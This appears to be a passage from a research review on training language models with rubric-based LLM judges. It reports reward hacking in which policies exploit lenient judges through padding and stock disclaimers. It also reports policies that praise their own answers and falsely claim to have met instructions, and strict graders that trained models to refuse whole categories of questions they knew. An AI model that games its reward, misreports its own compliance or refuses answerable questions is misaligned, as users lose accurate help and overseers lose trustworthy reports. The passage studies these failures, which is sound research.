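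By the end of training, most of the new credit the policy earned from the weak judge was therefore credit that no judge on the panel gave. The policy's reward kept rising, while the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Its HealthBench score followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

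Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both got higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

The climb in wrong credits is better evidence of reward hacking than the rate at any one checkpoint. Some wrong credits appear because the judge is inconsistent or the policy words an answer differently, and the rate was already 39% or more at the first checkpoint. The strong judge's steady 15–28% may also include legitimate disagreement. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 pairs of answers and criteria in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 in both fields, the panel's members 79 to 81,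 and GPT-4o-mini 76 and 75. Each configuration had only one training run, so some differences between configurations may be due to chance.

#### What the judges wrongly accepted

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of the 53,447 wrong credits in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds:

| Kind of error | Share | Example for the deposit question |
|---|---|---|
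| The answer meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a written demand and a deadline, but the answer mentions only the demand |
| The judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer says "check your local rules", and the judge credits it with saying that deadlines vary |
| The judge accepts a related point or a matching topic | 29.4% | The answer mentions mediation, and the judge credits it with mentioning small-claims court |

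The first kind persisted even though the grading prompt required judges to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the same near-misses rather than learned a new way to exploit the judge.

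All three errors plausibly favour longer answers, because a longer answer touches on more topics and gives a careless judge more text to match with a criterion. Consistent with this, answers in both fields grew more under the weak judge than under the strong one, with the same rubrics. But they also became much longer under the strong judge, so the judge's mistakes can't be the whole cause.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

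Checking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions. Then they computed how probable the same policy made each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalization gap is

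gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If an answer averages −1.3 per token without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean that the policy is just as likely to write rubric-satisfying answers when it can't see the rubric. Before any training, the policy could already write such answers when it saw the rubric. The panel gave its medical answers 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't.

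In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It narrowed throughout training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it narrowed only until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it was no use for deciding when to stop.

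The measure needs no outside judge, but it relies on the rubric and so shares its flaws. It shows whether the policy is still learning to write the answers the rubric describes. If those answers are too long or leave out something important, the gap can keep narrowing while the policy's answers get worse in other ways.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

This seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The average ratings without the rubric were:

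| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, but only completeness improved. The gain in reward came from criteria for including content. The answers met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, but their share for criteria about avoiding something slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, though the rating for safety fell slightly. Disclaimers are among the easiest things to add, since one stock sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical question.

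The same three models gave both verdicts, so the reversal comes from the criteria they applied, not from a built-in preference for long answers. But the instructions for judging without the rubric weren't neutral either. They required separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, and a lower score for a long list with several mistakes than for a shorter answer with none. Some of the 78.4% probably reflects those instructions, and a prompt that only asked which answer was better might have produced a smaller majority.

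The drop in factual correctness seems to come from the policy making more statements, not from a larger share of them being false. The judges rated correctness by counting errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so a longer answer scores lower even if its share of false statements stays the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). A patient reading the whole answer would still meet more errors.

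Ratings fell less when the judge used in training was stronger. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

On HealthBench questions, responses from the strong medical run's policy became only 1.7 times as long, and their overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24. The smaller increase in length is a more direct explanation for this milder pattern than HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues link the pattern to those rubrics, but the policy never trained on them, and the judges in this comparison didn't see them.

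All of this evidence is correlational. Nobody retrained the policy with the same content criteria and more weight on brevity or accuracy, which would be the clearest test of whether the rubrics caused the padding.

### When a preference for detail is right

A judge that always preferred short answers would also train bad habits into a model. The original model met barely a quarter of the content criteria in the medical rubrics, so its answers left out useful material. Training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score by about half, so some of the extra text must have contained what physicians wanted to see.

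Extra detail is useful when it is true and the reader needs it. A tenant whose landlord ignores letters needs to hear about small-claims court, but doesn't need a third reminder that laws vary. One test is to delete the detail and ask whether the reader would understand less or do something worse. The result depends on the question. In an example from RewardBench, one of the datasets in Cao and colleagues' collection, a user asks why the second batch of pancakes browns so much faster. The answer labelled as better discusses residual heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan, while the shorter one says only that the pan is already hot. The extra detail is useful here because the user asked for an explanation.

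Extra text may not help a model answer a plain factual question. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model that normally reasons at length on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with the first few tokens of a direct answer, its average response fell from 1,255 to 891 tokens and its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. They suggest that unnecessary associations can lead a model away from a fact it has already learned.

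Even there, brevity wasn't the best strategy. When Mao and colleagues trained the model with correctness as the reward, its accuracy reached 28.3%, and it gave a direct answer first and then reconsidered it. On difficult mathematics it kept its step-by-step reasoning, and its score rose slightly, from 80.5 to 81.5. The experiment used an answer key instead of a judge, and most of the text was probably reasoning that a user wouldn't read. It still shows that a model can learn different lengths for different questions when it is rewarded for getting each one right. A judge that uses the same style of rubric for every prompt gives the model less incentive to vary its length.

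### Attempts to control length

The simplest fix is to include conciseness in the judge's criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derived a general rubric from only 70 pairs of answers with known preferences. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that explained the preference, checked whether they picked the preferred answer, and revised them if they didn't. The method then kept about 60 criteria that overlapped as little as possible and grouped them under five headings. The resulting rubric explicitly prioritizes clarity and conciseness.

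A judge with this rubric labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new answers during training. They compared it with models trained on labels from other reward models. Two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, report win rates both as measured and after a correction for style or length:

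| Source of the training labels | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Judge with the learned rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the correction lowered the score of the model trained with Skywork by 4.8 points and raised the rubric-trained model's by 2.8, so the rubric-trained model relied less on style for its wins. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's criteria on clarity and conciseness.

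The AlpacaEval figures are less favourable. The length correction raised the original model's win rate by 2.7 points but lowered the rubric-trained model's by 0.6, which suggests that the rubric-trained model's answers had also become longer. The comparison figures come from another research group, and the comparison didn't include a version of the rubric without conciseness. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't let a policy keep searching for high-scoring answers, so the rubric was under less optimisation pressure than a judge in reinforcement learning would be.

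Naming a criterion also doesn't determine how much weight a judge gives it. Cao and colleagues gave four judges rubrics with the six attributes that best predicted the labels of each dataset. All four then agreed with the labels more often, but for the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted attribute weights moved further from those that best explained the labels. A developer who adds "be concise" to a list of content criteria can't assume that the judge will give it enough weight to offset them.

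#### Penalties outside the judge

A developer can instead compute a length penalty with a program and add it to the judge's score. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, did this for a model that reasons about sounds before answering. Their judge scored the reasoning against a rubric, which encouraged longer reasoning, so they added a term that falls with every token:

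reward = outcome reward + γ × rubric score + δ × (1 − length / *L*)

The outcome reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct, *L* is a reference length, and γ and δ set the importance of the other two terms. Meeting a criterion with weight *w* raises the reward only if it takes fewer than γ*wL*/δ extra tokens. If γ and δ were equal and *L* were 1,000, the limit for a criterion with a tenth of the total weight would be 100 tokens. Yu and colleagues report that the length of the reasoning stabilized without growing indefinitely or collapsing.

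Raj and colleagues had more trouble with length in the Indic reasoning model described earlier, because their judge received only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. They tried three ways to control the length of this reasoning.

The first gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning. The reasoning's average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. This happened because some answer in a group is always the shortest, so the bonus keeps favouring further cuts however little reasoning is left. The judge's score could discourage those cuts only if they made the final answer worse in a way the judge detected, and it evidently didn't detect enough to stop them. In the audio experiment, by contrast, cutting the reasoning would have directly lost rubric points, and a wrong answer would have lost the outcome reward.

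The second design reduced the reward for reasoning shorter or longer than a target length. Reasoning still became 60% shorter, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. A fixed target pushes the reasoning for every problem towards the same length, although a hard problem may need several times as much as an easy one.

The third design, which Raj and colleagues adopted, penalises only reasoning beyond a generous limit. Below the limit there is no penalty to reduce, so the policy gains nothing by cutting useful steps. They report that this preserved the quality the judge measured, but they give no separate benchmark results for it, and they used it in a research version of the model that they didn't release.

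The same approach could work for visible answers, with a length limit that depends on the question. It would allow a full explanation where one is useful and still penalize unnecessary additions. But a length limit doesn't correct the judge's other mistakes, and a policy that can no longer earn more reward by writing more may learn to exploit another feature that the judge overrates.

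## How judges shape directness, confidence and abstention

Many judges reward directness in answers of any length. Directness can mean putting the answer first, leaving out hedges such as "probably" or "in most places", or giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know". Putting the answer first suits almost any reader, but dropping hedges and never abstaining are good habits only if the model is right.

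A judge can reward all three when the developer wanted only one. Suppose a tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep part of my deposit because of nail holes in the wall?" The policy writes four answers, and the rubric asks only for a direct answer. The judge might score them like this:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Deposits cause many disputes, so it helps to define some terms. Small nail holes usually count as normal wear, so probably not." | 5 | −0.34 |
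| "Probably not. Small nail holes usually count as normal wear, but some leases treat them as damage." | 7 | +0.56 |
| "No. Nail holes are normal wear, and your landlord must return the full deposit." | 8 | +1.01 |
| "I don't know. It depends on your lease and your country." | 3 | −1.24 |

The developer intended the two points for dropping the preamble, but not the extra point for "No" over "Probably not". That extra point rewards worse advice, because the tenant's lease may well mention nail holes. GRPO gives "No" almost twice the advantage of "Probably not". A criterion that described the intended habit, such as "the first sentence answers the question", would score both answers equally.

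A prompt can easily conflate these habits. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rate how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100 and instructs it to place a short, decisive answer near 100. That is sensible for measuring tone, since a bare "Paris" sounds certain. In a judge's prompt, the same rule would make brevity count as certainty. Judges can rate the habits separately when asked, as they did for Cao and colleagues.

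"Confidence" is also ambiguous. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models more confident, meaning that their probabilities become more concentrated and their outputs more alike. A model that always answered "it depends" would be very confident in this sense. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the reverse case. A model assigns 70% probability to each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its probabilities are accurate, but it words every reply as "The answer is X". A judge given only the text can assess the wording but not the probabilities behind it.

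### Do judges prefer confident wording?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether tone alone affects a judge's preference. A language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, one more assertive than the other but with the same facts. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters then judged which was better. The table gives the range across the five judges.

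| How the judge reached its verdict | Extra verdicts for the assertive summary | Explanations that matched the confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with a short explanation | 4–11 per 100 | 48–67% |
| By accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 8–14 per 100 | 50–70% |
| From notes with quotations, which it could not change later | 0–2 per 100 | 18–26% |

Listing criteria in a rubric seems to have made the judges more susceptible to tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns undeserved credit under headings such as fluency. Fixing the evidence first nearly removed the effect. This may be partly because these judges called 82–94% of equivalent pairs a tie, which left few verdicts for tone to change. But the judges with listed criteria also called 71–84% of such pairs a tie, and tone affected their verdicts most. The study reports no confidence intervals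 and covers only summaries, so the difference between the first two rows is less certain than the difference between them and the third.

Newer and larger judges also react to hedges. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed versions of 504 research papers. Adding hedges to a confidently worded version lowered all three models' scores, as did adding boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim) to a cautious version. Removing boosters had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which preferred the version that kept them. These judges seem to penalize hedges more consistently than they reward boosters, so a policy trained against them would probably gain more by deleting "may" than by adding "clearly". The edits were mechanical, though, and a paper with extra words inserted may just read worse.

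Whether human readers share this dislike matters, because a judge that copies a human preference is at least doing what its developer might want. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges that are now two years old on single answers and pairs of answers containing expressions of certainty or doubt. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, the models marked down expressions of uncertainty, while people did not.

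### Kimi K2's rubrics

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* from Moonshot AI describes a core rubric that favours succinct replies and, when the user expects a choice, a single well-defined answer. Another core rubric penalises flattery and remarks about the question itself. Two stricter rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid a reply from opening with praise for the user or the question and from including any clause that explains why the reply is good.

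The rule against self-justification guards against closing lines such as "this covers everything you asked", which can raise a judge's score without helping the user. Moonshot AI added a separate check for replies that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

Kimi K2's developers concede that these rubrics may favour confident, assertive replies even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. They say the rules forbid self-assessment, including disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and that the preference for one clear answer discourages replies that are cautious or offer several perspectives. But neither of the two strict rules, as printed, mentions hedging. The judge may have applied the ban on self-assessment more broadly than its wording, or the full instructions may have gone further. The developers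 suggest handling uncertainty with more nuance in future versions, but they don't measure how often Kimi K2 overstates its certainty.

### From a judge's preference to a model's habit

The evidence so far is about what judges prefer, plus one developer's warning, and none of the experiments on tone trained a model. A policy can learn a judge's preference about hedging only if it writes both hedged and unhedged answers to the same prompt. If those answers are otherwise equally good, even a slight preference can produce a full-sized update, because GRPO removes the scale of the scores.

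Training with a rubric-based reward can also teach a model to end its replies by summarizing or assessing its own answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares policies trained with different rubric-based rewards and counts surface habits in their replies to 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following. Before training, the policy ended 10 replies this way, and in one of them it claimed to have met the instructions. After GRPO with the Rubric-ARM reward, it ended 133 replies this way and made such a claim in 56 of them. It also failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. With another reward, Rubric-RM, it ended 17 replies this way, made such a claim in one, and failed 34% of the capital-letter instructions.

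Moonshot AI's rule forbids this habit. The result shows that a judge can train a policy to praise its own answers, but not that judges generally train policies not to hedge. Only one of the rewards in the comparison produced the pattern at this scale, and a policy can praise its own answer while still hedging the claims in it.

DeVilling argues more broadly that a reward built on people's satisfaction favours assertion whether or not the model knows the answer, because people rate a complete, confident answer above an admission of ignorance. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples and earlier literature, with no training experiment, and it concerns human ratings rather than judge models. Reinforcement learning can also increase abstention. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), the reward gave credit for abstaining on questions that had no answer. During training, the model abstained more on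 those questions and became more accurate on answerable ones, while its replies grew shorter. Whether a model learns to assert or abstain therefore depends on what the reward favours, which makes abstention a good behaviour for measuring a judge's influence.

### Training a model to answer or say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how graders influence abstention in 814 training runs. The models they trained, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, either answered a short factual question or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is right more than half the time.

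Each run used GRPO for 120 steps, with eight answers per question and a fairly strong KL penalty. The policy trained on 750 questions from one of three datasets, TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open, and then answered about 750 new ones. Yue and Vance scored the new answers from 0 to 100 using what they called the true reward, which is the same reward with the answer's actual correctness in place of the grader's verdict. An answer counted as right if it matched the answer key or if Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it after seeing the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with these judgments on 93% of the items they could settle.

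The graders differed in what they knew:

- The answer key compared the policy's answer with stored correct answers.
- Five reference-free judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, among them Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-2-13B, saw only the question and the answer.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 also judged without a reference answer but was far stronger.
- One version of the Qwen judge saw the correct answer.
- The policy's own majority vote used neither labels nor a judge.
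- Several artificial graders made errors that Yue and Vance had placed by hand.

#### How strictness changes what pays

Each smaller judge returned a probability that an answer was correct, and a higher acceptance threshold made the judge stricter. Yue and Vance call each threshold setting a cut. At the default cut, a judge accepted any answer it rated above 0.5. For the 50% and 35% cuts, they raised the threshold until the judge accepted about 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the key-matched cut, the judge accepted as many answers as matched the answer key.

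A judge's errors move the point at which answering pays. Suppose the policy is right with probability *p*, and the judge rejects a share *f* of right answers and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones. The expected reward for answering is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*w*. It exceeds the 0.5 paid for "I don't know" when

*p* > (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *f* − *w*)

The table shows the result of applying this to the Qwen judge's error rates on Llama's PopQA answers, alongside what Llama did on new questions after training.

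| Cut | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Chance of being right above which answering pays | New questions declined | New questions answered wrongly | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 13% | 49% | about 3% | 1% | 18% | 81.7 |
| Key-matched | 26% | 18% | 57% | 26% | 6% | 81.0 |
| 50% | 42% | 6% | 85% | 48% | 2% | 74.3 |
| 35% | 56% | 2% | never pays on average | 61% | under 1% | 69.0 |

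The default judge accepted wrong answers so often that even a wild guess got more reward on average than abstaining, and the policy almost stopped abstaining. For comparison, the untrained model scored 80.7, and a policy trained with the answer key scored 83.7 with 11% wrong answers. At the 35% cut, the judge rejected more than half of right answers, so even a policy that was always right would have received less reward by answering every question than by abstaining on all of them. Such a policy could still gain reward by answering only the questions on which the judge tended to accept right answers.

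Telling a judge to be strict can have little effect. Yue and Vance told the Qwen judge to say yes only if the answer was fully correct and the judge was certain, but it still accepted 76% of Llama's answers, against 80% with the ordinary prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a much larger effect of wording. A long, detailed prompt cut the measured leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Adding a demand for certainty is a smaller change than adding detailed instructions, which may explain the difference. Despite this change in leniency, accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% across the paper's 60 judge designs, so accuracy reveals little about strictness.

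Raising the reward for "I don't know" didn't remove the need for a strict judge threshold. Under GRPO, raising it often changes nothing. If four of eight samples give the same rejected answer and four abstain, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages whether abstaining earns 0.5 or 0.85. Yue and Vance therefore left out the division and raised the reward to 0.85. When the answer key supplied the rewards for answers, the trained Qwen policy declined 38% of new questions and got 16% wrong. When the Qwen judge supplied them at its default threshold, the policy declined only 17% and got 33% wrong, because the judge kept accepting wrong answers.

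### What a grader knows about single answers

One hope for strong judges is that their knowledge passes to the policy. In these experiments, hardly any of it reached new questions.

Mistaken rewards for particular wrong answers didn't have much effect on new questions either. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. An artificial grader showed this more clearly. It accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern a model could detect. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions it accepted only 35–36%, as expected by chance.

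Yue and Vance tested whether correct verdicts taught anything more general by comparing each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained policy. They sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy, and the rule abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained on as many questions as the trained policy did. If the grader had taught the policy which of its answers to trust, the trained policy should have done better than this rule.

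None of the three groups of trained policies clearly outscored the rule. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below it on average. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but both of these intervals include zero.

An average could hide facts learned in one place and lost in another, so Yue and Vance also tracked individual questions. With these three graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Policies trained on their own vote, which contained no outside information, also changed 0.8 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 from right to wrong. Compared with those policies, the answer key's knowledge added 0.4 correct answers per hundred, Sonnet's added 0.8 and the reference-reading judge's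 added 1.2. The estimate of about one corrected answer per hundred new questions comes from these differences.

A reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and the grader is unavailable when the policy answers a new question. The policy must then rely on its own uncertainty, which training teaches it to act on in a single answer instead of 32 samples. This adds little knowledge, but it saves computation and, with the answer key, raised the Qwen policy's true reward on PopQA from 65.3 to 71.4.

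### How doubt about a kind of question spreads

A judge's treatment of a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. Before training, Llama answered "Rome" in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, it said "I don't know". It also said this for the capitals of the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

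Yue and Vance tested this on 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. In the training set, Llama had correctly named the capitals of only twelve former states, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

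The judge rejected right answers even to some questions it could answer itself. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for the Roman Republic, but the 35% cut required more than 0.98. On TriviaQA, when asked directly, it could answer between 67% and 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer. A very strict threshold turns slight doubt into rejection, and the Qwen judge was slightly less confident about former states.

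The policy then exaggerated the difference. At the 35% cut, the OLMo judge accepted 54% of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals and 16% of those about former ones. After training, the policy refused 5% of questions about present-day capitals and 89% of those about former ones. The break-even calculation suggests a reason. If the policy can recognise a kind of question but can't predict individual verdicts, it does best to answer all questions of the kinds whose answers the judge usually accepts and refuse all the others. This explains the direction of the change better than its size. A formula based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges, and at the key-matched cut Llama refused 42% of questions about former capitals, although the Qwen judge would have rejected only 30% of its right answers.

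#### Changing twelve verdicts

Some other difference between the judges could have caused the refusals, so Yue and Vance built graders that used no judge. One copied the Qwen judge's rejections on the training questions at the lenient, key-matched cut. They then set its verdicts on the twelve known former-state capitals by hand and left the rest unchanged. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. These figures are averages of three runs, with ranges of 0–13% and 79–100%.

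A second version copied the Mistral judge's rejections at the strict 35% cut and rejected none, four, eight or all of the twelve:

| Training answers about former states rejected | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting four former-state answers among 750 training questions was enough to make Llama stop giving most answers of that kind. When none were rejected, it still lost almost a third of them, so general strictness causes part of the loss.

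Which answers a grader rejects matters more than how many it rejects. When a grader rejected whole other types of question but no answers about capitals, the policies declined 66–72% of new questions but still answered nearly all those about former capitals. When another grader rejected a similar number of answers at random, Llama declined 95% of questions about former capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. To stop answering one category while still answering a similar one, a policy needs training in which the first is rejected and the second is accepted.

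After training with strict judges, Llama could still name most of the capitals it refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 95% of them. The refusals also extended to other questions. Yue and Vance ran the saved models on 2,569 new PopQA questions, including some of the form "In what country is X?" Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the questions they had reliably answered before. Policies trained with random rejections, matched for how often they abstained, refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

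### Why overall scores and a panel missed the loss

The obvious metrics to monitor, accuracy and the abstention rate, do not reveal that a policy has stopped answering a category of questions it knows. The regular PopQA test contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, out of 750 questions. Refusing all 11 loses half a point of true reward on each, which lowers the overall score by about 0.7 on the 100-point scale. In the experiment with twelve hand-set verdicts, the policy that had stopped answering the category abstained on 6% of test questions, compared with 8% for the policy that still answered it. Its reward by the answer key was 71.4 instead of 74.1, a gap that could easily be mistaken for variation between runs.

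Strict judges also changed which questions policies refused more than how many they refused. Across the three datasets, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that had the same overall rate of abstention. A developer who saw only the total would find nothing unusual. Yue and Vance recommend sorting refusals by kind of question after training, and checking before training which kinds of reliable answer the judge rejects. The check before training needs no labels if it uses answers on which nearly all the policy's samples agree.

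Judges from different developers shared these doubts, which limits how much a panel can help by outvoting a single judge. When one of the four main judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and made the panel as strict as a single judge at the 35% cut. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies trained with it refused 95% of questions about former capitals with Llama and 85% with Qwen.

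The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did, so the result doesn't rule out every use of voting. With a looser threshold, the panel would have accepted as few wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% cut while rejecting only two to four of the twelve, but nobody trained a policy with that version.

### Why the form of an answer carries over

The form of answers also carried over to new questions. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, and its answers were about twice as long as before. When an artificial grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. In the most extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty gave the same invented sentence to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted that sentence.

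A policy can reuse a sentence pattern on any question, but feedback that a particular answer was wrong helps with only one. Yue and Vance compared these effects by dividing each effect on new questions by the same effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for arbitrary accepted answers, 0.67 for rewarded long answers, and 0.77 to 0.87 for rejections of visible types of question. When they instead rejected a random half of every type, which left the policy no pattern to recognise, the ratio was 0.04.

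The longer style sometimes helped. Among the NQ-open questions that Llama got wrong before training and still answered afterwards, it answered about a third correctly in the longer style, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Most of the examples that Yue and Vance read were real corrections of a date or place, though the audit's grading was generous for a few.

Hedges are also part of an answer's form. These results suggest that if a judge scores unhedged answers higher, the habit of leaving out hedges would transfer to new questions much more readily than any facts the policy learned. This is an inference, since the policies could reply only with a few words or "I don't know" and so had no room to add "probably".

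### The policy's own vote as a reward

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, the policy may not need an informed grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they accepted the majority answer. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The procedure needed 24,000 short samples per training set, while a live judge needed up to 30,720 calls in every run.

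Averaged over two policies and three datasets, this vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. It works because agreement among samples tracks correctness fairly well, and the policy can estimate that agreement on unseen questions. The vote also doesn't depend on how a separate judge treats former states. Qwen policies trained on it refused 9% of questions about former capitals they had known, and Llama policies refused 11%, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge.

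The near-tie with the answer key somewhat overstates how well the vote works. On NQ-open, the key's string matching rejected 37–39% of right answers, and four of the six Qwen runs trained with it ended up answering every question with "I don't know". Even without those four runs in the comparison, the vote came out ahead on NQ-open for both policies. On the other two datasets, where the key made fewer mistakes, the vote was about 1.2 points behind on average.

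Most of that deficit comes from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the vote fell 3.4 points short because the policy often gave the same wrong answer across samples. Its answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a cut of 20 rewarded many confident errors. Two earlier runs with a cut of 27 had matched the answer key. Finding the right cut takes a sample of labelled questions, so the method still needs some labels. Policies trained with better-informed graders also earned more than the vote's, by an average of 2.0 points for Sonnet and 3.1 for the judge with the reference answer, with no loss of the capitals.

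These results all come from policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions, with two to six runs for most combinations of policy and grader. Some results vary a lot between runs. For example, at the key-matched cut, the five Llama policies trained with the Qwen judge refused from 10% to 68% of the former capitals. With the KL penalty, 8–17% of answers to new questions differed from the untrained policy's, compared with 22–94% without it, so the finding that knowledge stays nearly unchanged may not hold for less constrained training.

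Results may differ on open-ended tasks. As a first step, Yue and Vance had two judges score untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless requests, which the models could also refuse. The judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so there was no pattern for a trained model to pick up. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy on this task.

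## How the judge's strength and reasoning change the result

Changing the judge can change the resulting policy even when the rubric, prompts and starting model stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in separate runs with five different judges. They used the medical prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and every judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade. Each run used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and stopped after 100 steps.

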